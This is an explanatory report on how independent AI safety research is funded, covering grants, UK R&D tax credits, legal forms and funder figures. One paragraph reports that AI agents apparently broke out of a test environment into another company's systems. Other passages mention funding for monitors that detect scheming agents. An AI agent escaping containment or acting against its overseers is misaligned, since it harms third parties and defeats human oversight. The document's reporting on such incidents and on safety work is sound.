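# Public grants and tax credits as financing for AI safety research that earns no revenue

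## Why safety research earns little, and who pays for it now

AI safety research is the study of how AI systems go wrong, or could go wrong, and how to prevent it. The companies that build the most capable systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, do much of this research and pay for it themselves. Universities, charities and small firms do independent safety research outside those companies. They produce papers, proofs, tests and warnings, almost none of which bring in revenue, so they look for non-dilutive funding, which is money they can receive without giving up shares in the organisation. The two main kinds that governments offer are grants and refundable tax credits. A refundable tax credit is a tax reduction based on research spending, which the state pays out in cash if the claimant owes no tax. How much grants and credits can help a small research group depends on why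 its work earns so little and who already pays for it.

### What the research produces, and who would buy it

An interpretability team, which tries to trace a model's behaviour to computations inside it, might spend a year finding a pattern of internal activity that accompanies deceptive answers in one freely available model. Once the team publishes its paper, every developer can try the method for free. A developer could pay for exclusive use, but then other developers' systems would go unchecked, and the team did the work because it worries about all of them. The method may also turn out to be useless in practice. Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), acknowledged in its 2025 *Request for Proposals* that real-world uses of interpretability had so far been limited, and that researchers had found few cases where such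 methods beat ones that look only at a model's inputs and outputs. It wanted to fund the work anyway, as part of a call worth about $40m, but a commercial customer would probably have lost interest.

A proof about oversight is even harder to sell. Some mathematicians study debate, a scheme in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker judge, to find the conditions under which the honest side can always win. The result is a theorem with assumptions about what the judge can check and how much computing power each debater has. A developer has to see the theorem to decide whether it is worth money, and after that has no need to buy it. The most useful result might even be a proof that some scheme cannot work, which saves other people years but has no customer. Fundamental research also often takes years or decades to yield techniques anyone can apply, according to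 Open Philanthropy.

Tests for dangerous capabilities are a little different because they have a buyer. They measure whether a model can help with something like a cyberattack or making a pathogen. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, has paid for several. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists SecureBio, for testing whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm, and the University of Illinois, for testing the cybersecurity risks of agents that operate computers. Developers want to know whether their own models have these capabilities, but they want the results privately, and most of the value to everyone else comes from publication. A developer has the least reason to pay for publication when the results are bad, and a tester who depends on developers' fees has a reason to go easy on them.

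In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. OpenAI brought in two outside organisations to investigate: Redwood Research and METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises. Redwood depends on philanthropic money, and TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) puts its grant from Coefficient Giving at $36.6m. The public got a report on the incident, and a foundation had paid to keep one of the investigators running.

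Safety work does sell where the customer keeps most of the benefit. A bank that runs AI agents on its own systems will pay for software that monitors them and blocks unauthorised transfers, because the bank bears the loss if an agent misbehaves. The vendor can also cut off a bank that stops paying. Companies pay to have their chatbots tested before launch for much the same reasons. Investors are putting more money into this market. *What are the fundraising trends in the AI safety market?* counts about $369m of investment in 20 deals in 2024 and about $626m in 25 deals in 2025, though its publisher, New Market Pitch, sells market reports, so the numbers deserve some caution.

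Safety work that can be sold often covers the same subjects as work that earns nothing. Apollo Research, another of the Forum's grantees, received money to build monitors that look for signs of scheming (an AI agent pursuing hidden aims) without access to the agent's internals. Anyone can use a published study of such a monitor for free, but a maintained version that plugs into a customer's systems is a product. In China, according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*, independent safety work has almost no money, and some companies try to sell safety as a service. Under such conditions, monitoring tools would probably do fairly well and proofs about debate would do badly.

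### Spillovers and the financing gap

Economists have two long-standing arguments for spending public money on research, and they apply to different organisations.

The older explanation concerns spillovers, the benefits of research that go to people who did not pay for it. Richard Nelson set it out in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959). Let *C* be the cost of a project, *B* its total benefit to society and *s* the share of that benefit that the firm doing the research can capture. Society gains from the project if *B* is greater than *C*, but the firm will pay for it only if *sB* is greater than *C*. Projects for which *sB* < *C* < *B* are therefore worth doing but stay undone. If a test costs £200,000 and spares various people £1m of harm, society gains, but a firm that can capture a tenth of the benefit would lose £100,000, and for a published proof the share a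 firm can capture is close to zero.

Kenneth Arrow pointed out in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) that nobody needs to buy information, whether a theorem or anything else, once they have seen it. He added that charging for information is wasteful even where it is possible, because the price turns away users who would cost nothing to serve.

Nelson made an exception for large firms with many lines of business, which can expect to use unpredictable results somewhere and so will do some basic research at their own expense. The big AI companies fit that description fairly well, and they do a lot of safety research. Wojciech Zaremba, who runs the AI resilience programme at the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI, concedes that the companies invest substantially in the safety of their models, but still argues in *Resilience in the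 age of AI* for independent institutions to evaluate them. On Nelson's reasoning, the spillover case is strongest for results that embarrass a developer or mostly help its rivals and the public, and weakest for research that a developer would do anyway to make its own product behave as intended.

The other argument is that a firm may fail to find backers for its research even if it could capture the whole benefit. Bronwyn Hall and Josh Lerner reviewed this argument in *The Financing of R&D and Innovation* (2010). Founders know far more about a project's chances than outside investors do, and explaining enough to convince investors risks giving the idea away. Most research spending also goes on the salaries of people who take their knowledge with them when they leave, so a bank has nothing to seize if the firm fails. Investors respond by asking for a higher return or by staying away. Hall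 and Lerner found good evidence of this for small and new firms and mixed evidence for large ones, and they concluded that venture capital (investment in young companies in exchange for shares) solves only part of the problem.

Worthwhile research can go undone because potential funders cannot judge it or because they cannot profit from it, and "financing gap" can refer to either problem. A start-up that plans to sell a monitoring tool mainly faces the first, which is the one Hall and Lerner describe. If the tool works, customers and investors will eventually fund it, so public support can be temporary. The spillover argument covers whatever the start-up publishes along the way. Better-informed investors would not help a non-profit that will never sell anything, because it has no return to share. Its claim on public money rests on spillovers and does not end after three years. Officials confuse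 the two problems when they justify a programme by the start-up's difficulty and then ask a non-profit for its route to market.

One part of Hall and Lerner's account does apply to the non-profit, because a donor also has to tell good alignment theory from bad and may find that as hard as an investor would.

A lack of sales does not by itself put investors off, since they have lately put billions of dollars into AI research without products. Singh (2026), in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites a count by The Economist of 29 new laboratories that raised $23bn over two years, though fewer than 35 per cent of them had released anything commercial. One of them, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $8bn and describes a safe superintelligence as its only product. These investors are buying a share in what could become one of the most valuable companies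 in the world. A group whose best outcome is a proof or a warning that everyone reads cannot offer them such a share.

### The kinds of money, and how each one moves

A grant is money for a stated purpose, usually with conditions, for which the funder receives no goods or services in return. A gift doesn't require the recipient to do any particular work, a contract buys goods or services, and equity is ownership that the organisation sells as shares. Grants come in two main forms, project grants and core funding, and for a small group the form can matter more than the amount.

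An invented example shows how grants and tax credits each affect a company's bank balance. The example lab is a UK company with six researchers that is preparing to sell but has no sales yet. It spends £1,000,000 a year, of which £750,000 is qualifying expenditure, the costs on which the tax authority calculates a research credit. That £750,000 consists of £550,000 for staff and £200,000 for computing. In January the lab wants to start a six-month dangerous-capability test that will cost £200,000.

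| Kind of money | What it is | How £200,000 reaches the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Gift | Money with no work promised in return | A donor transfers it in January. The lab owes no report. |
| Project grant | Money for a defined piece of work with a budget, an end date and reports | If the funder pays in arrears, the lab spends £100,000 by the end of March, reports on it and receives £100,000 in perhaps May. The other half follows the same course. |
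| Core funding | Money for the organisation as a whole, which it may spend as it judges best | A funder transfers it in January. The lab may run the test, pay the rent, or drop the test in March for a better idea. |
| Contract | Payment for a service or result that the buyer specifies | A developer orders the test, pays a quarter on signing and the rest on delivery, and may keep the results private. |
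| Equity | Money in exchange for shares | An investor transfers it in January and owns, say, a tenth of the company from then on. |
| Refundable tax credit | A tax reduction based on research spending, paid in cash to a claimant that owes no tax | The lab spends its £750,000 over the year, claims with its tax return after the year ends, and receives roughly £200,000 some months later. |

The tax credit figure assumes that the lab qualifies for enhanced R&D intensive support (ERIS), the UK's higher cash credit for loss-making small and medium companies that spend heavily on research. The credit is the only money in the table that does not depend on a funder, customer or investor choosing the lab, because any company that meets the legal conditions can claim it. However, the credit comes later, so the lab has to pay for the test with other money first.

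In practice, funders use these labels more loosely than the table does. The Packard Foundation, an American family foundation, has supported the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists from different countries. Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records two twelve-month grants for the dialogues, $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026, the second described as "core support". A one-year grant for a single activity gives a director little of the freedom that core funding should bring. Coefficient Giving's 2025 grant to BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety work, is a much clearer case of core funding because it provides $25.6m of general support over three years.

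Some funders give credits instead of cash. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for adapting models. These credits could cover part of the example lab's computing bill if its project suits the service, but not its £550,000 of salaries.

### Who pays now

Philanthropy pays for most of the independent safety research that has been counted. The fullest list comes from Manifund, a platform where researchers post proposals and donors fund them. Manifund is itself one of the funders. The figures below are from its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) as it stood on 1 November. The right-hand column shows what each 2026 figure is based on, because the kinds of evidence differ greatly.

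| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | The funder's own allocation for the year |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Manifund's estimate, with no published list of safety grants |
| Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors | $60m | $200m | A target on a page that Longview has since removed |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit | $30m | $100m | An upper limit that also covers other causes |
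| Astralis Foundation, a UK non-profit | not known | $100m | A plan in a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Recommendations from its main round |
| Lightcone Commons, a new joint fund | $0 | $45m | A forecast, with no results published by 1 November |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15m | $40m | Private communications |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | Manifund's estimate |
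| Four smaller funders | about $7m | about $33m | Mostly projections from part of the year |

The columns add up to roughly $570m for 2025 and $1.85bn for 2026. Both totals count some money twice, as Manifund warns, because funders give to one another. The totals also don't show how few people the listed funders depend on. Coefficient Giving accounts for over 70 per cent of the 2025 total, and most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Moskovitz also supplies $29m of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round, and the Estonian programmer Jaan Tallinn supplies the rest. Both men also back Lightcone Commons.

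The totals cover much more than research. Kairos raised $50m from Coefficient Giving for two years of support for university groups and other ways into the field. In 2026, Astralis and Macroscopic opened a call worth about $10m for work on what countries other than the US and China should do (Astralis Foundation, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*). Nobody seems to publish a figure for independent technical research alone. The nearest is probably Coefficient Giving's total for its technical safety, security and fieldbuilding grants, which *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives as $168m in 2024, $351m in 2025 and a projected $1bn or more in 2026. Manifund's Trace database lists about $3.5bn in safety grants since 2007, but Manifund cautions that an AI system assigns most of the cause labels and that totals for funders who do not report are guesses.

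AI companies give less in cash, and much of what they offer comes with conditions or in kind. The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund started in 2023 with just over $10m from its member companies and several philanthropists. One of its rounds gave more than $5m to 11 projects out of over 100 proposals, and the Forum now plans to spend the remaining money on narrow, urgent problems. Mercor, which sells training data to AI developers, has promised $5m. NVIDIA has promised UK researchers computing that it values at $250m over five years. OpenAI runs a fellowship from September 2026 to February 2027 that, according to TNW's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship*, gives outside researchers a stipend, computing and mentors from OpenAI's staff, and expects a substantial piece of research by the end. The fellowship does not pay a research group's overheads, the shared costs such as rent, accounts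 and management, though it may suit an individual for five months.

Manifund's table does not include governments. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, leads the Alignment Project, a grant fund of over £27m that combines state, company and philanthropic money but does not disclose how much each contributor gave. OpenAI, one of the contributors, said it chose the fund partly because AISI already had a pool of expert-reviewed proposals waiting. In the US, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, which offers university-led teams about $1.5m each for a year's work on interpretability, control and related subjects. Even if all of the Alignment Project's money came from the state, it would equal only about two per cent of the private sum for 2026. This comparison leaves out any research tax credits that safety companies receive, because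 Manifund tracks donors.

### Money announced and money paid

The OpenAI Foundation has paid out far less than it has committed. It has committed $25bn to health research and AI resilience, but The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025) noted that the Foundation had not said how fast it would pay this out. Zaremba wrote of more than $1bn across several programmes over the following year, and of more than $130m in AI resilience grants that the Foundation was still finalising. By late September 2026, according to a press report that Manifund cites, the Foundation had announced $815m of commitments, approved over $750m in grant agreements and paid out nearly $200m across all causes. How much of the $200m went to AI safety is unknown, because the Foundation had still not published its list of AI resilience grants as of 1 November. Model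 safety is one of four parts of AI resilience, alongside pandemic prevention, the defence of critical computer systems and the effects of AI on young people.

Coefficient Giving's figures are firmer, but they also need care because they are commitments, which can cover several years. Its 2026 decisions include $160m for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving; more than $70m over two years for Redwood; and $68m over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Some of this money will be paid after 2026, which may be why the published totals do not quite fit together. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects it to give away $2bn in 2026, about half of it to global health charities, TNW reported. That leaves about $1bn for everything else, but Coefficient plans to commit more than that to AI safety alone, and another $150m has already gone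 to biosecurity.

Funders can also cut recommended grants after announcing them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund reduced the total of its 2026 round by about $1.4m within two weeks of announcing it, and publicly withdrew one grant because of statements the recipient had made. A small lab that had hired someone because of the announcement would have been in trouble if its grant was cut.

### Whether private money closes the gap

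Private funding has perhaps tripled in a year, and many people in the field expect far more. Berger told an interviewer that AI wealth could add about $40bn a year to American philanthropy once Anthropic and OpenAI were on the stock market. That figure, which covers all causes, comes from an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who assumed that donors would give away a tenth of some $370bn in philanthropic assets each year. Berger sees guardrails for AI as a natural job for philanthropy because government will not move as fast. If he is right, the case for public grants gets weaker every year, but the evidence so far is mixed.

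Some funders decide quickly. Coefficient Giving approved $10m for a mathematicians' institute 12 days after the first conversation, and BlueDot decides on grants of up to $20,000 in five days on average. Small early grants can also help new groups get established. Manifund cites Timaeus, a research group that started on $143,000 from four Manifund grantmakers in August 2023 and later merged into Resolution. Manifund chose that example while raising money, so it is little guide to how many promising groups never got initial funding.

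Other evidence suggests that funders are now shorter of capacity to judge researchers than of money, which is Hall and Lerner's problem in a philanthropic setting. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on doing more. FAR.AI, an independent lab, received $12m from Open Philanthropy to pass on to other researchers. FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* explains that the lab could consider only people nominated by established experts, because it lacked the capacity to evaluate anyone else. The OpenAI Foundation offers no way to apply for safety funding, and Astralis accepts no unsolicited requests. A capable group unknown to funders and their advisers could therefore remain unfunded even as total funding triples.

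The number of projects that competent reviewers approve but nobody funds is a better measure of the funding gap than the rejection rate, since many proposals deserve rejection. OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) drew more than 1,000 entries for at most $2m, which shows little beyond demand. In a small 2026 round, grantmaking.ai, a new initiative that Manifund hosts, distributed $1m among 33 projects out of 581 applications. Its reviewers had endorsed 91, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from that round. Some may have found money elsewhere, and an endorsement is only an opinion. Still, if several funders published the same count every year, it would show whether the gap was closing.

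The new money also depends on the fortunes of the companies that the research is supposed to examine. TNW argues that if AI shares collapse, the budget for scrutinising AI will shrink just as the need for scrutiny grows. For *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked a handful of people in the field how likely the leading AI companies were to lose something like 80 per cent of their value within two years. One reported that the AI model Claude had answered 10 per cent, but said their own guess would have been higher. Another thought that safety funding might be worth less in such a world. Either TNW or this second respondent could be right, depending on why values fall. If AI progress has stalled, there is less to fear, but after a serious accident researchers would have more work to do and less money to do it with. Government grants and tax credits ought to be steadier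 than the new money after an accident, though perhaps not by much. Anthropic employees have told one of Chen's respondents that a slowdown in AI would bring down the whole economy, which would presumably shrink public budgets too.

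## Choosing a legal form

Funders sign agreements with organisations, and the UK pays research tax credits only to companies, so a founder has to choose a legal form before receiving either kind of money. A UK charity cannot claim a research tax credit. A company can, but a grant programme may offer it investment instead of the grant a charity would get.

### What each form allows

An ordinary company belongs to its shareholders. In a public-benefit company, the directors must weigh a stated mission alongside the shareholders' interests. Many US states offer this form as the public benefit corporation, or PBC. The nearest UK equivalent is probably the community interest company, which must serve a community and can pay shareholders only limited amounts. A charity has no owners, so it has no shares to sell. The American equivalent is a 501(c)(3) organisation, named after the section of the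 tax code that exempts it.

A university group is usually not a separate legal entity, so the university holds its grants and employs its staff. Independent researchers can similarly use a host organisation, which receives and administers a grant for people who cannot hold it themselves. A fiscal sponsor is a charity that does this and also accepts donations for a project, usually in return for a percentage of the money. Some charities own a trading subsidiary, a company that does their commercial work.

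| Legal form | Government grant | UK research tax credit | Donations | Investment for shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary company | From some funders, within subsidy limits | Yes, if it trades; a small, research-intensive company can also claim while preparing to trade | Possible, but donors generally get no tax relief | Yes |
| Public-benefit company | As for an ordinary company | As for an ordinary company | As for an ordinary company, though the mission may reassure donors | Yes, with limits on payouts in a UK community interest company |
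| Charity or US 501(c)(3) | Yes | No | Yes, with tax relief for donors | No |
| University group | Yes, through the university | No | Yes, through the university | Only through a spin-out company |
| Project under a host organisation or fiscal sponsor | Yes, if the funder accepts the host | No, if the host is a charity or university | Yes, if the host is a charity | No |
| Charity with a trading subsidiary | Yes, usually through the charity | Only the subsidiary, on the same terms as other companies | Yes, through the charity | Only in the subsidiary |

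### Trading, preparing to trade and never selling

Whether an organisation can claim a tax credit depends on what it plans to do with its research as well as on its legal form. The standard UK relief is the merged R&D expenditure credit, a taxable credit of 20 per cent of qualifying expenditure. According to the UK tax authority (HMRC) in its guidance *Research and Development (R&D) tax relief*, companies can claim it if they are trading, are chargeable to corporation tax (the tax on company profits) and have a project that meets a scientific test.

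Doing research is not necessarily a trade. *CIRD81400*, a page of HMRC's internal manual, explains that a trader generally has to have contracts to provide goods or services to others for a reward. In *Clarifying Trading Status for R&D Tax Relief Claims*, Megan Young of the tax advisers Ryan argues that a company can be trading before it has made any sales, but that preparing premises or buying equipment is only setting up. On this reading, a lab that has hired engineers and written a business plan is not yet trading, but one that has signed a contract to monitor a bank's AI agents probably is, even if the bank has yet to pay.

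The example lab has no customers yet, so it cannot claim the merged credit. It can use ERIS instead, because Part 13 of the Corporation Tax Act 2009 makes an exception for small and medium companies that are preparing to trade and put at least 30 per cent of their total spending into research. The company elects in writing to be treated as having made a trading loss of 186 per cent of its qualifying expenditure, then exchanges that loss for cash. For the example lab, the cash is the roughly £200,000 a year described earlier. HMRC's *CIRD122300* adds that the company must make the election within two years of the end of the accounting period, include all its qualifying research costs for that period, and be a going concern.

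A company that makes no election falls under the normal rule in HMRC's *CIRD90200*, which treats money spent before trading as if it were spent on the day trading began. Only costs from the previous seven years count. If the example lab took this route and found its first customer in three years, it would get nothing until then, which could easily be too late.

Both reliefs use the definition in Part 13, under which research counts only if it relates to a trade that the company carries on or if the company intends to derive a trade from it. The official notes on *Chapter 2* of the Act state that research before trading need not lead to a trade, and the current law does not require it to either.

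If the six researchers in the example lab decide to publish everything and never sell anything, they no longer meet the definition and lose the entire credit, even though their costs are the same and their work is just as scientific. Registering as a charity would not help, because the law excludes charities by name. A company that honestly plans to sell a monitoring product can therefore receive public money through the tax system even if the product fails, while a group with no such plan cannot, even if it proves a theorem that everyone uses. If the group said it planned a product when it did not, its claim for the credit would be false.

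Selling something else does not necessarily help either. Ross Martin's *SME R&D tax relief denied on sub-contractor expenditure* summarises a 2024 tribunal case about Strictly Money, a company that was trying to start a technology business and did some consulting on the side. The tribunal decided that the technology business was at too early a stage to be a trade. The consulting was a trade, but the research costs were unrelated to it, so the company could not deduct them from its consulting profits and its claim failed. The case concerned an older relief, and part of the claim had the further problem that a subcontractor had done no meaningful work. Even so, a group that trains civil servants for a fee should not expect the training to support a claim for its work on debate.

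The connection between the research and the trade can be fairly loose, though. Part 13 covers research that may lead to an extension of an existing trade, and HMRC's manual gives the example of a drug company whose medical research benefits the whole community. On this basis, a company that sells tests of AI models could probably claim for research into better tests, even if it published the results.

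### Why charities and universities are left out

Some universities claimed the credit when it was new. In response, the government excluded universities and charities from claiming for spending from 1 August 2015. HMRC's policy paper *Corporation Tax* states that they were never meant to claim. Part 13 now also excludes health service bodies and scientific research associations, so even a legal form designed for research does not give access to the credit. HMRC's *CTM41100* explains that scientific research associations get much the same tax exemptions as charities. In the US, the federal research credit reduces a company's tax bills, and a tax-exempt non-profit generally cannot use it.

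HMRC says the reliefs exist to correct the underinvestment that spillovers cause, so it is odd to exclude groups that give all their results away. The usual defence is that the credit is for business research, and that the state supports universities and charities in other ways. This is fairly convincing for universities, which can apply to research councils. It is much weaker for a small safety charity, which gets tax relief on its donations but may have no regular public research funding.

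Charitably funded research can still qualify for a credit if the funder pays for it under a contract. Under Part 13, a company can claim for research contracted out to it by a charity, a university, or any other client not acting in the course of a taxable trade. When an ordinary UK business contracts out research, the business generally makes the claim itself. A foundation could therefore hire a company to carry out a year of interpretability experiments instead of giving it a grant, and the company could claim the credit. The contract must be genuine and require the company to deliver work, so the researchers would have less freedom to change direction than they would with a gift or core funding. VAT might also add to the price.

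A charity can also claim through a trading subsidiary. The 2015 exclusion does not affect spin-out companies that commercialise a charity's or university's research, according to Charity Tax Group's *Research and Development Tax Credit (RDEC)*. The subsidiary must still do or commission research and trade or intend to trade, so this option suits work on a monitoring tool it plans to sell, but not work that produces only theorems.

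### Why grant funders may prefer a non-profit

Tax considerations alone favour setting up a company, but a founder seeking money from the Alignment Project might well choose a non-profit instead. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), issued for the fund's first round, states that non-profits and universities typically receive grants, while for-profit companies may receive investment in exchange for a stake in the company. Such investment does not suit a company that wants non-dilutive funding. Only some of the fund's backers would consider for-profit applicants at all.

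The wording leaves some room for grants to companies. AISI also explained a limit on grants to enterprises, which would hardly be needed if no enterprise could receive one. Under UK subsidy law, an enterprise is roughly a body that offers goods or services on a market. AISI warned that it might reject an enterprise that had received more than £315,000 in such grants over three fiscal years. The example lab will spend about £3m in that time, so the limit is only about a tenth of its costs.

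The grant limit generally does not apply to universities and non-profits, but this depends on their activities. AISI gives the example of a research body that sells AI models commercially, which could count as an enterprise. A lab's first customer contract may therefore both make it eligible for the merged credit and bring it under the grant limit.

As a company, the example lab can expect about £200,000 a year from ERIS, which it may spend as it likes. As a charity, it would have to raise an extra £200,000 a year in grants and donations to make up the difference. A single Alignment Project grant could do that, since most are worth between £50,000 and £1m, but the lab would have to win it and spend it on the agreed project. A company is probably the better choice for a team with a real product in mind. A team without one has no credit to lose and is usually better off becoming a charity or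 finding a host.

Finding a host is easier than setting up a charity, but the host has a lot of control. AISI required the lead applicant to have an employment contract with the host throughout the grant, so a PhD student who was not a university employee could take part only as a collaborator. The funders sign their agreement with the host and pay it directly. The host pays any collaborators and bears the risk if they fail to deliver. If a researcher moves to another university during the project, the agreement ends. AISI said it would usually pair independent researchers with a host, but elsewhere in the same document it promised only to consider this case by case.

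### Organisations that changed form

Apollo Research, which tests models for AI companies, started under a fiscal sponsor in 2023. In January 2026, it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation because demand for its work was growing faster than a non-profit could meet it (Apollo Research, 2026). It raised money from investors to build monitoring products for AI coding agents, while philanthropy continued to pay for its governance work and some of its research.

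Apollo's new company had to buy the intellectual property it wanted from the non-profit, at a price assessed by an outside firm that Apollo hired. The non-profit keeps its remaining funds and has to spend them on its own mission, though Apollo had not settled the details. To protect the company's mission, Apollo reserved one of its three board seats for an independent director who may put the mission ahead of other considerations, and a second such seat if the board grows to six. The first independent director is Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for his forecasts of AI progress, but the other directors can outvote him.

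Luthien, a younger safety group, made the same change in 2026 for more immediate reasons. It had joined a start-up programme that accepted only for-profit companies, it found grant cycles too slow, and it was still waiting for the US tax authority to decide whether donations to it were tax-deductible. Luthien had to discuss its existing grants with every supporter and handle each grant separately. The new company did not have to value or buy any intellectual property, because the founders had signed theirs over when they incorporated it. Its charter provides for a director to guard the mission, but Luthien has put off appointing one and has not set a date.

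OpenAI is far larger, but its history shows how much harder the change becomes once the business is valuable. It started as a non-profit and has had a for-profit company underneath it since 2019, a version of the charity with a trading subsidiary. Under a December 2024 plan, the non-profit would have sold its controlling shares. The AI Safety Newsletter reported that former employees criticised the plan and Elon Musk, a co-founder, sued over it. In May 2025, OpenAI (2025) set out a new plan for the company to become a public benefit corporation and the non-profit to keep control. It announced the change in October.

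A UK group that starts as a charity and later converts to a company also permanently loses tax credits on what it spent as a charity. The charity's spending does not count as the new company's expenditure, and HMRC's manual excludes anything spent before the company existed. If the example lab had spent its first two years as a charity, it would have missed about £400,000 in credits. The company could not claim for buying the charity's intellectual property either, because Part 13 limits qualifying expenditure to categories such as staff, software and computing. A team that expects to sell something within a few years should therefore consider setting up the company at the start, perhaps alongside a charity that holds the donations. Converting a company into a charity is likely to be harder once investors own part of it, since they would have to give up or sell their shares.

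## Finding and winning a government grant

Once a group has chosen a legal form, it can look for a government programme that accepts that form. Only a few governments have run programmes for AI safety research, and most of the calls below have closed.

| Programme | Size | Who can apply | Latest call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic Safety Grants (AISI, UK) | £200,000 each for 12 months | UK-based applicants with a host organisation | Closed in November 2024 |
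| Challenge Fund (AISI, UK) | £50,000 to £200,000 each, £5m in total | Universities and non-profits in any country | Closed in August 2025 |
| Alignment Project (AISI and partners) | £50,000 to £1m each, over £27m in total | Universities, non-profits and companies in any country | Closed, with no similar round likely in 2026 |
| Safeguarded AI (ARIA, a UK research agency) | £59m in total at its launch | Depends on the call | 2025 |
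| AI Forge (DARPA and the National Science Foundation, US) | About $1.5m per team for a year | University-led teams | 2026 |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (National Science Foundation, US) | $20m in total | US universities and non-profits | 2023, now closed |
| Small Business Innovation Research, or SBIR (US agencies) | Set by each agency | US companies with up to 500 employees | Varies by agency |
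| Horizon Europe (EU) | Set by each call | Usually at least three organisations from different countries | Regular calls until 2027 |

AISI's first scheme, the Systemic Safety Grants, funded research on the risks that AI brings to systems such as hospitals, financial markets and power grids. AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants* set out a plan for about 20 exploratory projects, and its *Grants* lists 20 as chosen. The grants were worth £200,000 over 12 months, according to C2D3's *AI Safety Institute*, which was written for researchers at Cambridge. AISI planned to follow them with larger awards. The eligibility rule is in ResearchConnect's *First Call of Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants to Open Soon*, and the closing date is in the *Systemic AI Safety Grants scheme* (2024) notice.

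The Challenge Fund, which the UK government announced as a £5m programme, covered a wider range of security questions and asked for research that would not happen without the grant. Contracts Finder (2025), a government notice site, gave the fund's closing date as 1 August 2025. AISI published two different sets of terms. On its own website, it promised to shortlist within two to four weeks and pay monthly. On the government's grants portal, it allowed 12 weeks to shortlist and another 12 to decide, and planned to pay at the end of the project. A small charity that could have managed on the website's terms might have run out of money under the portal's, so an applicant should find out which terms the grant agreement follows before hiring anyone.

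The Alignment Project is the largest of AISI's three programmes. AISI had announced a second round for summer 2026, but by August it thought it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year (AISI, *The Alignment Project*). It expected to run more academic grant programmes, but these may not help a charity or company outside a university.

The share of costs that a funder covers can matter as much as the size of the grant, because a small group has to find the rest elsewhere. AISI pays all the eligible costs of an Alignment Project grant. ARIA does the same for Safeguarded AI, which aims to give AI systems mathematical safety guarantees. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI TA2 Phase 1 Proposal Guidelines* (2025) allowed applicants to offer their own money where it would improve or speed up the work, but did not require it. Horizon Europe pays all eligible costs of research projects, but usually only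 70 per cent of a company's costs in projects closer to the market. The National Science Foundation pays a university's direct costs plus overheads at a rate it has negotiated with the federal government. SBIR awards generally cover the company's costs and allow a small profit.

Countries also differ in which legal forms they support. SBIR accepts only for-profit companies, so an American safety group that became a non-profit to attract donations is ineligible. Congress let SBIR's legal authority lapse at the end of September 2025, so a company should check that an agency is taking proposals before writing one. The two National Science Foundation programmes in the table favour universities. Horizon Europe accepts almost any legal form, and UK groups have been able to join on equal terms since 2024. However, a group of six would need partners abroad and someone with time to manage them.

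Canada and Australia put money into the Alignment Project, the British fund. Canada's AI safety institute and CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, backed it from the start, and Australia's AI safety institute joined later. *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative* (Davidson, 2025) publicised the fund's call to CIFAR's readers. The fund accepted applicants from any country, so researchers in Canada and Australia could apply for money that their own governments had helped to provide.

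### From expression of interest to final report

The Alignment Project fund has closed, but its procedure is still worth knowing because AISI used nearly the same one earlier for the Challenge Fund and may well use it again.

Applications to AISI's Alignment Project opened on 30 July 2025 and closed on 10 September. Applicants first confirmed that an eligible organisation backed the proposal, then filled in an expression of interest, a short preliminary application. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* set a limit of 500 words for the problem, 500 for the deliverables and timetable, and 200 for the budget. Applicants also listed their five most relevant earlier outputs, which could be papers, patents or products.

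AISI checked eligibility and passed the eligible proposals to its research sponsors, the experts who would later advise the shortlisted applicants. According to AISI's *How to apply*, applicants would hear the outcome on 17 September, one week after the deadline. If AISI kept to this timetable, the sponsors had little time to judge several hundred proposals, though some had presumably arrived early.

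Each shortlisted applicant then spent three or four weeks working with a sponsor to turn the expression of interest into a full proposal with a detailed budget. The sponsor could suggest a narrower question or a better method, point out risks and check the final draft. A panel then assessed the proposal. AISI kept sponsors off this panel because they might have argued for projects they had helped to write. A selection board made the final decision, and each funder in the coalition could also score proposals by its own criteria.

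AISI planned to tell applicants its decisions between 5 and 19 November and wanted projects to start within about two weeks of signing. That timetable suits a group whose researchers are already on the payroll. Applicants who needed to recruit could ask for a later start, and AISI promised not to reject a strong proposal just because it had posts to fill. Applicants could not negotiate the funding agreement for projects paid for by the UK government, but other funders could use their own terms.

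During the project, the group reports every month and typically has a monthly call with its sponsor. It also submits a monthly claim for what it has already spent, so it needs some cash of its own to begin. AISI would consider one advance payment only in exceptional cases. At the end, the group submits a report on its findings, deliverables and impact, and AISI checks whether the project has met all the agreed outcomes.

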